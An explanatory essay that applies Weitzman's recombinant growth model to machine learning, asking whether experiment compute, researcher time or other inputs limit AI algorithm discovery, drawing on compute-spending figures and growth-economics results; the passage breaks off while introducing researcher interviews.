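# Is experiment compute the limit on AI algorithm discovery? Weitzman's recombinant growth model applied to machine learning

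## How machine learning methods are found and tested

In machine learning, a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as the next word. Researchers can improve these networks by using more computation or by finding methods that achieve more with the same computation. The search for better methods is called algorithm discovery, and it requires both ideas and the computing power to test them. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, and researchers disagree about how much faster methods would improve if AI did nearly all of the intellectual work.

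### Training and its cost in operations

Training is the procedure that sets the parameters, which start at nearly random values. A computer feeds the network a batch of text and measures its error in predicting each next word (the loss). It then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. A training run is the whole procedure, from the starting values to the finished model. A toy run takes minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

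This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. SmolLM3, the small language model described in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, a much larger model, took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, required far less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that all the models trained for that paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/250,000 of the low estimate for GPT-4o.

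"Compute" can mean either the total number of operations or the speed of the hardware in FLOP per second. Barnett distinguishes the two because some ideas need few operations in total but many chips at once.

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define gains in efficiency by comparing two methods. If a new method A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method A with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method. A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same performance.

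The gain is written as a function of C because it can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design language researchers previously favoured. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So a claim that one method is "ten times more efficient" than another is incomplete without the scale. This dependence on scale also makes past progress harder to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and they attribute most of the rest to a couple of changes whose advantage grows with compute.

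### A method is a bundle of parts

A training method is a collection of choices. The architecture determines which operations the network applies to the text and in what order. The optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the parameters, and the learning-rate schedule sets how large those changes are at each stage of the run. The data mixture sets how much of the training text comes from web pages, computer code, mathematics and other sources. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule determines which attempts the training should make more likely. Reward design is the choice of that scoring rule. There are also dozens of smaller choices, such as how the network represents word order.

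Most advances add or replace only one part of an existing method. Barnett went through the technical reports of two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and listed 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training on text. They include a way of cutting text into tokens, a modified optimizer called AdamW, and a way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range with less computation. None of these is enough to train a model on its own. Even the Transformer, the largest single step on the list, reused a mechanism called attention from earlier translation networks.

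Developers build whole models in the same way. According to Hugging Face, the Kimi K2 team started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and the Qwen team started its first models from Llama's. Hugging Face's engineers recommend that everybody start from a proven architecture, because it builds on the results of thousands of earlier experiments that then don't have to be repeated.

If new methods are mostly combinations of parts, the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of parts. Suppose a team has a working method and 20 optional changes. It can pick two of them in 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways. It can pick any set of them, from none to all 20, in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, because each change doubles the number of possible sets. A team that could finish a thousand training runs a day would need almost three years to try them all. Barnett's 36 innovations, treated the same way, would give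 630 pairs and about 69 billion sets.

These totals are rough. Some changes exclude one another, since a network needs only one scheme for word order, and many of the million sets would be nearly identical. But many choices have more than two settings, such as the proportions in a data mixture, which a team can vary endlessly.

The more serious objection is that nobody would need to try a million sets of changes if the changes did not affect each other. Twenty runs, one for each change, would be enough to find the ones that help, and their gains could then be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring the gain from each of a series of changes separately. Multiplying those gains predicted that the full modern method would be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM baseline, but the measured figure was 7.9. The changes overlapped, so one of them contributed much less once the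 others were in place. The models were very small, and the interaction was mild, since the combination still comfortably beat the baseline. Even so, the result shows that testing changes separately can misestimate their combined effect by a factor of nearly three.

### Why somebody has to run the experiment

No theory can yet predict how good a model will be from a description of its training method alone. The model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters that adjust to each other during training, and people's intuitions about the outcome are often wrong. Hugging Face's engineers give the example of training on a large collection of scientific papers. This does not reliably produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers are carefully written and full of knowledge, probably because academic style is so narrow. The engineers conclude that "reasoning alone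 isn't enough" and that machine learning is an experimental science.

The basic experiment is a controlled comparison. A researcher trains one model with the existing method and another with a single change to it, using the same data and amount of compute, then compares their losses on text excluded from training. Gundlach and colleagues instead fixed the loss and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach it, which gives the compute-equivalent gain directly. Most of the single changes they examined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. An ablation makes the same kind of comparison after removing a part from a full method, to measure how much that part contributed.

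Testing changes one at a time matters because a typical training run combines several. *Ablations*, an entry in a practitioner's online glossary, describes someone who adds a new reward term and enlarges the batches in the same week, then sees the score jump. Either change could be the cause, and finding out which requires another run with one of them removed.

A new architecture may work best with a different learning rate from the old one, so comparing both at the old one's best setting would be unfair to the new one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network. They also trained the LSTM without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not simply memorise a small dataset. LSTMs used to be trained with dropout, but it was unnecessary with the abundant web text in these experiments, and removing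 it improved the LSTM considerably. Keeping it would have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage. Each of these checks requires additional runs, so testing one idea usually takes more compute than training two models.

No team can test every combination, so practitioners start with a proven baseline and test one promising change at a time. If the change helps, they adopt it and test the next one against the new baseline. Hugging Face's engineers call this derisking, and their rule is never to change anything without a test that shows a benefit. They want tests to be fast enough that they can run many, and reliable enough that they do not mistake noise for a real effect.

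For 20 changes taken in a fixed order, the step-by-step procedure needs 20 runs after the baseline. A more careful team could try all the remaining changes in every round and keep the best, which takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. Both are a tiny fraction of the about a million possible combinations. But both procedures can miss a pair of changes that only help together, because each change would fail its own test and be dropped. We can't tell from these counts how often such pairs occur in practice.

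Some innovations, however, can be tested without training a full model. They compute exactly the same result with fewer resources, for instance by rearranging the arithmetic to use less memory. The finished model would be mathematically identical, so a few steps on the real hardware are enough to measure the saving. Barnett found that 9 of his 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations to develop. One of them, ZeRO, which splits the stored state of a training run across many chips, still needed hardware as fast as about fifty H100s.

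### Three uses of the same chips

An AI company uses compute for three things. The first is experiments to find out which methods work, and the compute they use is called experiment compute. The second is training the models it releases, which ends with the largest step, the final training run. The third is inference, which means running finished models, both to answer customers and to help the company's own research department.

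Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of research and development compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, but also to generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of actual operations than of spending.

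Inference competes with research for the same compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. In 2025 the company's compute was split roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, favoured research more heavily in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill went to serving customers and an estimated 66% or more to training, research and internal use, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chips can serve customers or run experiments.

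Internal use includes automated researchers, which are AI systems that propose, code, run and interpret experiments. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic told investors Claude increasingly runs experiments and writes code. Anthropic also told them that the value of its internal Claude use has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay, since April 2026. That value is based on the prices Anthropic charges customers, not what it paid for the chips, and it includes work unrelated to algorithm discovery. Still, a large amount of the work people used to do at these companies now runs on inference compute.

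An automated researcher thus uses compute both to think and to run its experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model these uses separately. If K is a company's inference compute, A the quality of its algorithms and c the compute that one automated researcher needs, the company can run A × K / c researchers. Their experiments use a separate quantity, research compute, which does not grow just because there are more researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, also separates the two, with the leading company in 2027 using only 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Those figures are guesses about a possible future, but they illustrate how little compute thinking might take compared with testing.

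In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argued that the ultimate limit to economic growth is people's capacity to process potential new ideas, not their capacity to come up with them. He was writing about whole economies, so applying his model to machine learning is an interpretation. Whitfill and Wu describe two sides of the dispute about AI. More and better thinking might lead to experiments so well chosen and designed that a laboratory would need far fewer of them, or ideas might eventually have to go through compute-heavy trials no matter who thought of them. It is therefore an open question whether progress would depend on the compute available for testing if AI systems could supply ideas in any quantity.

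## Weitzman's model: from too few ideas to too many to test

Before Weitzman, growth economists treated knowledge as something that research produces. According to *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006), most of their models produced steady long-run growth by restricting how research turns into knowledge, so the modeller partly assumed the result. Weitzman tried to derive how research turns into knowledge from a description of where new ideas come from. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A successful cross can then be a parent in later crosses, just as a successful new idea can be combined with other ideas.

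### Counting the combinations

Let A be the number of useful ideas an economy already has. In the simplest version of the model, a new idea is a pair of old ones. Each idea can be paired with A − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are A(A − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs.

If researchers then add ten ideas, there are 110 ideas and 5,995 pairs. Of these, 1,045 are new: 1,000 join a new idea to an old one, and 45 join two new ideas. These new, untested pairs are the seed ideas, and H is their number in a given period:

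H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t − 1)), where C(A) = A(A − 1)/2

The same 10% growth from a stock of 1,000 ideas creates 104,950 seed ideas. So a stock ten times as large gives about a hundred times as many seed ideas.

In a small simulation, an economy starts with 100 ideas, and 1% of all pairs of ideas work. Each period, researchers test all the new pairs and add the successes, rounded down to a whole number, to the stock of ideas. Each test costs $1 million, and the economy produces $21 trillion per period, about what the United States produced in 2020.

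| Period | Ideas at the start | New pairs | Discoveries | Cost of testing every new pair | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion | 0.13% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | $1.6 trillion | 7.5% |
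| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | $153 trillion | 728% |

In each of the first four periods, the stock grows by 40% to 90% and the tests cost almost nothing compared with output. The stock then multiplies by about nine in period 5, and would multiply by almost 90 in period 6 if the tests were affordable. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) describes a random process in which existing items combine into new ones and occasionally disappear. That process also has a long period of little growth followed by a fairly sudden explosion.

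The explosion depends on starting with enough ideas. Starting from 50, the same rule gives 12 discoveries, then 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the process stops at 74 ideas. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so at a 1% success rate a discovery leads on average to less than one further discovery until the stock reaches about 100 ideas. A larger research budget would not help this economy, because it is short of ideas and already tests every pair it has.

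In period 6 the economy has more new pairs of ideas than it can afford to test. Even if it spent its entire output on tests, it could try only 21 million of the 153 million new pairs, and it would find 210,000 new ideas instead of 1.5 million. The size of the budget has little effect on when this happens. An economy that spent 3% of its output on tests, or $630 billion, would run out of money just one period earlier, in period 5. Making tests a thousand times cheaper, at $1,000 each, would add only one period of unrestricted growth, although it would make later discoveries much cheaper. An economy that spent everything on tests could then try all the new pairs in period 6, but not the roughly 1.2 trillion in period 7.

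### What happens when ideas become abundant

The simulation treats a test as something researchers either pay for or skip. In Weitzman's formula they spread their research spending, J, evenly over all H seed ideas, so each one receives J/H. The chance that a seed idea succeeds depends on that amount, and π(J/H) stands for this chance. (π is the name of a function here and has nothing to do with circles.) The number of discoveries in a period is the number of seed ideas times the chance that each one succeeds:

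ΔA = H × π(J/H)

The function π starts at zero, because a seed idea that nobody works on never becomes useful. It rises with effort, but each additional unit adds less than the one before, and it can never exceed 1. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, notes that the formula has constant returns to scale. If both the number of seed ideas and the spending double, each seed idea receives the same effort as before, so the number of discoveries doubles.

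Now hold J fixed and let H grow. Write x for J/H, the effort per seed idea. Because H = J/x, the number of discoveries equals J × π(x)/x. As H grows without bound, x shrinks towards zero. The ratio π(x)/x is the average slope of the curve between 0 and x, since the curve starts at zero, and over a shorter and shorter interval this average approaches the slope at zero itself, π′(0). Therefore

H × π(J/H) → π′(0) × J

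Discoveries no longer depend on the number of seed ideas, only on spending and on π′(0), the rate at which the first bit of effort on a fresh seed idea raises its chance of success.

One example is π(x) = 0.01(1 − e^(−x)), which gives a seed idea at most a 1% chance of success, however much effort researchers put into it. The function's slope at zero is 0.01.

| Seed ideas (H) | Discoveries with J = 10,000 | Discoveries with J = 20,000 |
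|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 63.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 95.2 | 181.3 |
| 1 million | 99.5 | 198.0 |
| 1 billion | 100.0 | 200.0 |

With 1,000 seed ideas, each one already receives so much effort that doubling the budget adds nothing, but having ten times as many ideas would raise discoveries from 10 to 63. With a million seed ideas, doubling the budget adds almost a hundred discoveries, while having a thousand times as many ideas adds half a discovery. At around 10,000 seed ideas, both inputs matter, so the shift from a shortage of ideas to a shortage of budget is gradual.

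The chance that any particular seed idea succeeds falls from 1 in 100 in the top row to 1 in 10 million in the bottom row. It falls only because the same budget is now spread over a billion pairs. The pairs are as good as before, so the decline doesn't show that good ideas are running out.

In machine learning, J would be a laboratory's experiment compute, plus anything else it spends on testing, and H would be the number of untried methods. AI systems that proposed a thousand times as many methods could help a laboratory in the top row find many more improvements, but would hardly increase the number found by one already in the lower rows. The formula doesn't determine which row applies, because that depends on how the number of untried methods compares with the budget for trying them.

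The number of ideas in each combination also makes no difference in the limit. A thousand ideas give 499,500 pairs but about 166 million sets of three, so an economy that combines ideas in threes runs short of testing capacity sooner. After that, its discoveries still approach π′(0) × J. Combinations explain why ideas become abundant, but they then have no effect on the growth rate. This is why Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asks what happened to Weitzman's insight that combinations should be important.

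### The cost of a discovery

The period-by-period version is awkward to solve, because the discoveries in one period depend on how much the stock grew in the previous one. Tsur and Zemel avoid this by letting time run continuously. Each new idea then creates C′(A) new combinations, where C′ is the rate at which the number of combinations rises with A. For pairs it is A − ½. If Ȧ is the number of discoveries per unit of time, seed ideas appear at the rate

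H = C′(A) × Ȧ

Let Y be the economy's output and s the share of it that goes to research, so that J = sY. Discoveries then arrive at the rate Ȧ = H × π(sY/H). If we replace H outside the function by C′(A) × Ȧ and divide both sides by Ȧ, we get

π(sY/H) = 1/C′(A)

This means that if a discovery creates 500 new pairs, each pair must have a 1 in 500 chance of success, so that one discovery leads on average to one more. Let π⁻¹ be the inverse of π, which gives the effort needed for a chosen chance of success. Solving for Ȧ gives

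Ȧ = sY / Φ(A), where Φ(A) = C′(A) × π⁻¹(1/C′(A))

Φ(A) is the expected cost of one discovery, because spending divided by Φ(A) gives the number of discoveries. It equals the number of new pairs one discovery creates multiplied by the effort each pair needs. Tsur and Zemel show that this cost never rises as knowledge accumulates and that it approaches 1/π′(0).

With the function from the table, a discovery costs about 165 units of spending when the stock is 150 ideas, 139 at 200, 105 at 1,000 and 100.5 at 10,000. The cost cannot fall below 1/0.01 = 100. In this example, a growing stock first makes discoveries much cheaper and then hardly affects their cost. Below about 100 ideas the equation has no solution, because even unlimited effort on each pair would not give one new discovery for every old one. The same shortage of ideas ended the simulation at 74.

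### Why growth continues

In Weitzman's model, growth continues at a steady percentage rate even when testing capacity runs short, because research spending is a share of output and output grows with knowledge. His phrase "ultimate limits to growth" therefore does not mean that growth stops.

Suppose an economy has no machines or buildings, each useful idea adds 100 units to yearly output, and 3% of that output goes to research. With A ideas, the economy spends 3 × A units a year on research. If each discovery costs 100 units, it finds 0.03 × A new ideas a year, so the number of ideas grows by 3% a year however many it already has. Doubling the research share to 6% would double this growth rate, but doubling the number of untested pairs would not change it.

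Growth would fade if spending on tests stayed fixed. If the economy in the simulation could spend at most $21 trillion per period on tests, it would find 210,000 ideas in every period from period 6 onwards. The stock of ideas would grow by 92% in period 7, 48% in period 8 and 32% in period 9, and the growth rate would keep falling towards zero. For machine learning, it therefore matters a lot whether the testing budget grows with progress, either because the laboratory buys more chips or because better algorithms let it run more tests on the chips it has.

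Weitzman's full model also includes capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Output is Y = F(K, A × L), where K is capital, L is the number of workers, and knowledge makes each worker more productive. If the economy invests a share s_K of its output in capital and a share s in research, its long-run growth rate is

g = F(s_K, s × L × π′(0))

This formula depends on the cost of a discovery, through π′(0), but not on the number of seed ideas. In a common version of F, capital receives a third of income and growth is proportional to π′(0) to the power of two thirds. If a discovery cost one eighth as much and the two shares stayed the same, the growth rate would be four times as high. In this model, a lower testing cost raises growth permanently.

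Weitzman fixes the share of income spent on research in advance. Tsur and Zemel instead let society choose it to maximise wellbeing over time, and they find that a growing economy settles on a constant share in the long run. Before that, it may spend nothing on research while it builds up capital, or put all its income into research until knowledge catches up.

An economy that makes this choice may also give up on research entirely. In Tsur and Zemel's model, the long-run growth rate is the return on investment minus people's impatience, divided by a measure of how much they dislike unequal consumption over time. With a return of 8%, impatience of 2% and a divisor of 2, the economy grows by 3% a year. In the version of F described above, doubling the cost of discoveries lowers the return to about 5% and growth to 1.5%. If discoveries cost eight times as much, the return falls to 2%, which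 is no higher than people's impatience, and growth ends. Even when the return is higher than impatience, an economy that starts with too little capital will stagnate. So when testing capacity is limited, growth continues only if tests are cheap enough to be worth paying for.

### What the result assumes about π

Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, state as a theorem Weitzman's result that the long-run growth rate is a positive constant if research receives a constant share of output. They require that π starts at zero, rises with effort, has diminishing returns and does not change over time. These conditions are not quite enough, and Privileggi (2010) adds that the slope at zero, π′(0), must be finite.

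The conclusion depends on this condition. Consider π(x) = 0.01(1 − e^(−√x)), which meets all the other conditions but is infinitely steep at zero. A seed idea again has at most a 1% chance of success. With J = 10,000, a thousand seed ideas give about 10 discoveries, a million give 952 and a billion give about 31,600. Spreading the same budget over more ideas always produces more discoveries, so the supply of ideas never stops mattering. The cost of a discovery falls towards zero instead of a fixed floor, so growth keeps accelerating.

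An infinite slope seems implausible for training runs, because a millionth of a run gives almost no information about whether a method works. It is less implausible for a researcher who can cross out hopeless proposals in seconds, but nobody has time to glance at each of a billion proposals. A finite but very steep slope would be enough to make the supply of ideas matter for a long time, so how much a quick first look can reveal matters in practice as well as in the mathematics.

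The slope also has to remain stable as knowledge accumulates. The hundredth improvement to a method may be harder to find than the tenth, or earlier discoveries may include tools that make later ones easier. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if combining ideas becomes steadily harder and new ideas are important enough for output, and it can explode if combining them becomes easier.

If the stripped-down economy grows at a steady 3% a year, compounded continuously, its stock of ideas doubles every 23 years. If π′(0) instead halves each time the stock doubles, the first doubling takes 33 years, the second 67 and the third 133. The economy keeps finding the same number of ideas each year, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If π′(0) doubles each time the stock doubles, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and the stock would become infinite after 33 years.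 That is impossible in a real economy, so the model would have to break down before then. Both cases start with the same growth rate and research share, so they can't be distinguished from one observation of current growth.

This is a serious weakness for forecasting. Limited testing capacity explains why an unlimited supply of ideas does not produce unlimited growth. But the steady rate comes from the additional assumption that a unit of testing always yields the same number of useful discoveries. The model gives no reason to expect this in machine learning or any other particular field.

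### A fixed cost per test

Researchers rarely spread a budget over everything they could try. A training run has a minimum size below which its result is useless, so a team usually tests some methods properly and leaves the others alone. Suppose each test costs c and a share h of tested ideas turn out to be real improvements. This share is the hit rate. With a budget of J the team can pay for J/c tests, but it can't test more seed ideas than it has. Hence

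discoveries = h × min(H, J/c)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With h = 1%, c = 1 and J = 10,000, the team can run 10,000 tests. A thousand seed ideas give 10 discoveries, 10,000 give 100, and a billion also give 100. The limit is the same as in the earlier table, but the switch is abrupt. Up to 10,000 seed ideas, more ideas lead to more discoveries and a larger budget does not. Beyond that, a larger budget or cheaper tests help and more ideas do not. A higher hit rate helps in both cases.

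Once ideas are abundant, a discovery costs c/h on average, which is the counterpart of 1/π′(0). In the simulation this is $1 million divided by 1%, or $100 million. But if a test below its minimum size reveals nothing, each idea's chance of success is zero for small amounts of effort, and its slope at zero effort is also zero. A team that spread its money evenly over a billion seed ideas would then find nothing, so it has to concentrate the money on as many ideas as it can test properly. To fit this into Weitzman's formula, we have to read π as the average chance of success across all seed ideas, including the ones nobody tests.

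The fixed-cost version is easier to work with for machine learning, because a laboratory could in principle measure every part of it. A team with enough compute for 200 tests a month and a hit rate of 5% finds 10 improvements a month, whether it has 1,000 candidates or 10,000. Doubling the experiment compute, halving the compute needed per test, or doubling the hit rate would each raise that to 20.

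The formula assumes the hit rate doesn't depend on the number of candidates, H, which is right if the team picks at random which ones to test. But if the team can recognise promising methods in advance, a longer list may give it 200 better ones to test, and the hit rate rises with H. More ideas then help even when testing capacity is short. How much they help depends on how well the team can judge methods it has not yet tried.

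Weitzman's J covers all research spending. His "processing" of ideas includes designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result, as well as running the experiment, so a limit on processing is not necessarily a limit on compute. Suppose a test costs $100, of which $60 pays for people's work and $40 for compute. If AI systems did that work for free, the same budget would pay for 2.5 times as many tests. If compute made up $90 of the $100, free labour would allow only 11% more tests.

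## Which resource AI laboratories are short of

To apply Weitzman's model to machine learning, we need a counterpart for each of its quantities.

| Symbol | In Weitzman's model | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Useful ideas the economy already has | Proven methods and parts that researchers can reuse |
| H | New, untested combinations | Seed ideas: changes and combinations nobody has tried |
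| J | Research spending | Everything a laboratory spends on testing, including chips and people |
| π(J/H) | Chance that a seed idea succeeds, given the effort spent on it | Chance that an untried method proves to be an improvement, given the resources spent on it |

Because J covers people's work as well as chips, Weitzman's conclusion would hold even if chips were free and skilled people were scarce. The claim that experiment compute limits algorithm discovery therefore goes beyond his model and needs separate evidence.

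Skilled researchers' time is the most obvious alternative to compute as the scarce resource. If every experiment takes a week of somebody's attention, a laboratory with too few researchers will leave chips idle. Human review could also be scarce, since people may have to check code and results before others build on them, and AI systems can produce both faster than people can read them.

Calendar time can also be scarce, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If ten experiments take a week each and each builds on the last, the series takes ten weeks, and more chips help only if they make each run faster. A laboratory could fit only two to four consecutive runs as long as GPT-4.5's into a year.

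Large amounts of labour and compute are also hard to use at once. Epoch AI has published a proposal to treat "parallelization technology" as a separate input to research. This technology is whatever lets an organisation divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to use them together. The proposal's author thinks a lack of raw inputs has usually mattered more so far.

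### How to find the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most. We can find it by imagining that we double each input in turn, with the others fixed, and asking how much faster the laboratory would progress.

Suppose a researcher costs $50,000 a month and can handle four experiments in that time, and each experiment uses $50,000 of compute. Two laboratories each spend $20 million a month on compute, enough for 400 experiments. One has 50 researchers and the other has 200.

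| | 50 researchers | 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments the researchers can handle | 200 | 800 |
| Experiments the chips can run | 400 | 400 |
| Compute's share of spending | 89% | 67% |
| Experiments per month | 200 | 400 |
| With twice the compute | 200 | 800 |
| With twice the researchers | 400 | 400 |

Compute takes a larger share of the budget in the smaller laboratory than in the other one. Yet half the smaller laboratory's chips are idle, so more chips would add nothing, while compute is the binding constraint in the other laboratory. A large compute bill therefore doesn't show that a laboratory is short of compute. With 100 researchers, the researcher and compute limits would both be 400 experiments, so doubling only one input would add no experiments.

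*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, applies the same reasoning to software teams. It draws on Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, a management theory in which speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process if the bottleneck is elsewhere.

Real laboratories are more flexible than this example. Researchers short of chips can design smaller experiments, and those short of time can have a computer try hundreds of settings automatically. A laboratory that can buy both inputs freely will shift its spending until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of progress. In that case, we can learn something from budget shares about how much each input contributes.

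But AI companies can't adjust that quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and that it usually pays more per unit for compute at short notice. The company is not short of money. It held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Weitzman measures testing capacity by spending, but for a company in this position, the number of chips it can get this year may be a better measure.

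### What the compute budgets show

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with nine tenths of it going to work other than final training runs. Figures from The Information, a technology news site, seem to conflict with this. It reported $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, which would make research a quarter of the total. Whitfill and Wu apply this three-to-one ratio to every company and year in their data.

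The two breakdowns count different things. The $3 billion and $1 billion figures follow OpenAI's own categories, and outsiders don't know how the company separates training from research. Epoch AI counts only the runs that directly produced released models as final training. OpenAI might count a test run in preparation for GPT-4.5, or a large model it never released, as training, but Epoch AI would not count either as final training.

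The $1 billion is also an accounting figure, because OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the $5 billion total, so Epoch AI's estimate rests partly on the same reports it seems to contradict. The reported figures came from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter of that year.

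OpenAI's experiment compute in 2024 therefore probably cost between $2 billion and $4.5 billion. The lower figure assumes all experiments count as research in the accounts, and the higher one includes artificial training data and unreleased models. Even the lower figure is about four times what Epoch AI attributes to final runs.

Development compute has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025. The final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so much of the increase probably went to experiments and other work before the final runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

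Anthropic spent at least an estimated $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure is about $1.1 million for each of the about 5,300 employees it had at the end of September, including lawyers and sales staff. The company doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and serving customers, so we can't calculate its experiment compute.

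Compute and infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 ($7.33 billion of $12.65 billion), according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. But as the example showed, a high share alone is weak evidence of what limits research.

The revenue Anthropic gave up to do research is better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that customers paid the company $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 for services that cost $2.38 billion to run. Anthropic also says that demand exceeded its available compute, so some of the chips it used for research could have earned several times their cost by serving customers. Yet it used most of its compute for training, research and internal work. This suggests that it considers additional research compute very valuable. It doesn't show that the value comes from experiments, since the same category includes final training runs and the AI systems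 its staff use.

### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure how much compute and researchers each contribute to progress. They collected data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two tasks, naming what a picture shows and locating the objects in it. They compared each model's performance with that of the baseline models that papers at the time tried to beat. They related the improvement to the compute used and to the "human capital" of the model's authors, a score that a neural network calculated from information such as their earlier publications and citations.

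Their formula is

rate of progress = constant × C^β × S^γ

for a given state of existing technology, where C is compute and S is human capital. The exponents β and γ are elasticities. If β is 0.15, then 1% more compute raises the rate of progress by about 0.15%. With both tasks combined, the estimates for compute are 0.145 and 0.176, depending on whether the calculation includes a time trend, and those for human capital are 0.278 and 0.298.

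Doubling compute multiplies progress by 2^β, an increase of 11% to 13%. Doubling human capital increases progress by 21% to 23%. By the doubling test, researchers were a tighter constraint than compute in computer vision during that decade.

The elasticities also imply that a laboratory able to buy both inputs freely would devote a share β/(β + γ) of its spending to compute. This share is between 29% and 44% across the different versions of the estimate. In American science and engineering, equipment typically takes between 3% and 20% of research spending. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was thus unusually dependent on equipment, although the larger share of spending would still go to people.

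These results are hard to apply to experiment compute in today's laboratories. The data include only published models, so they leave out the compute researchers spent on ideas that failed. Besiroglu and colleagues also measure progress by performance, so a larger version of an existing model counts as progress even if its method is no better. They acknowledge that the human capital score has no natural unit, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean. All the models are older than today's chatbots, whose training runs are far larger.

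The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is exactly 1. The scarcer input eventually limits output if σ is below 1, but not necessarily if σ is above 1. At exactly 1, adding researchers always helps, and each doubling of their number raises output by the same percentage. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption and found values of σ close to 1 in their data.

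### What researchers say holds them back

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour (the thinking part of research), while its compute for experiments and training kept growing as before.

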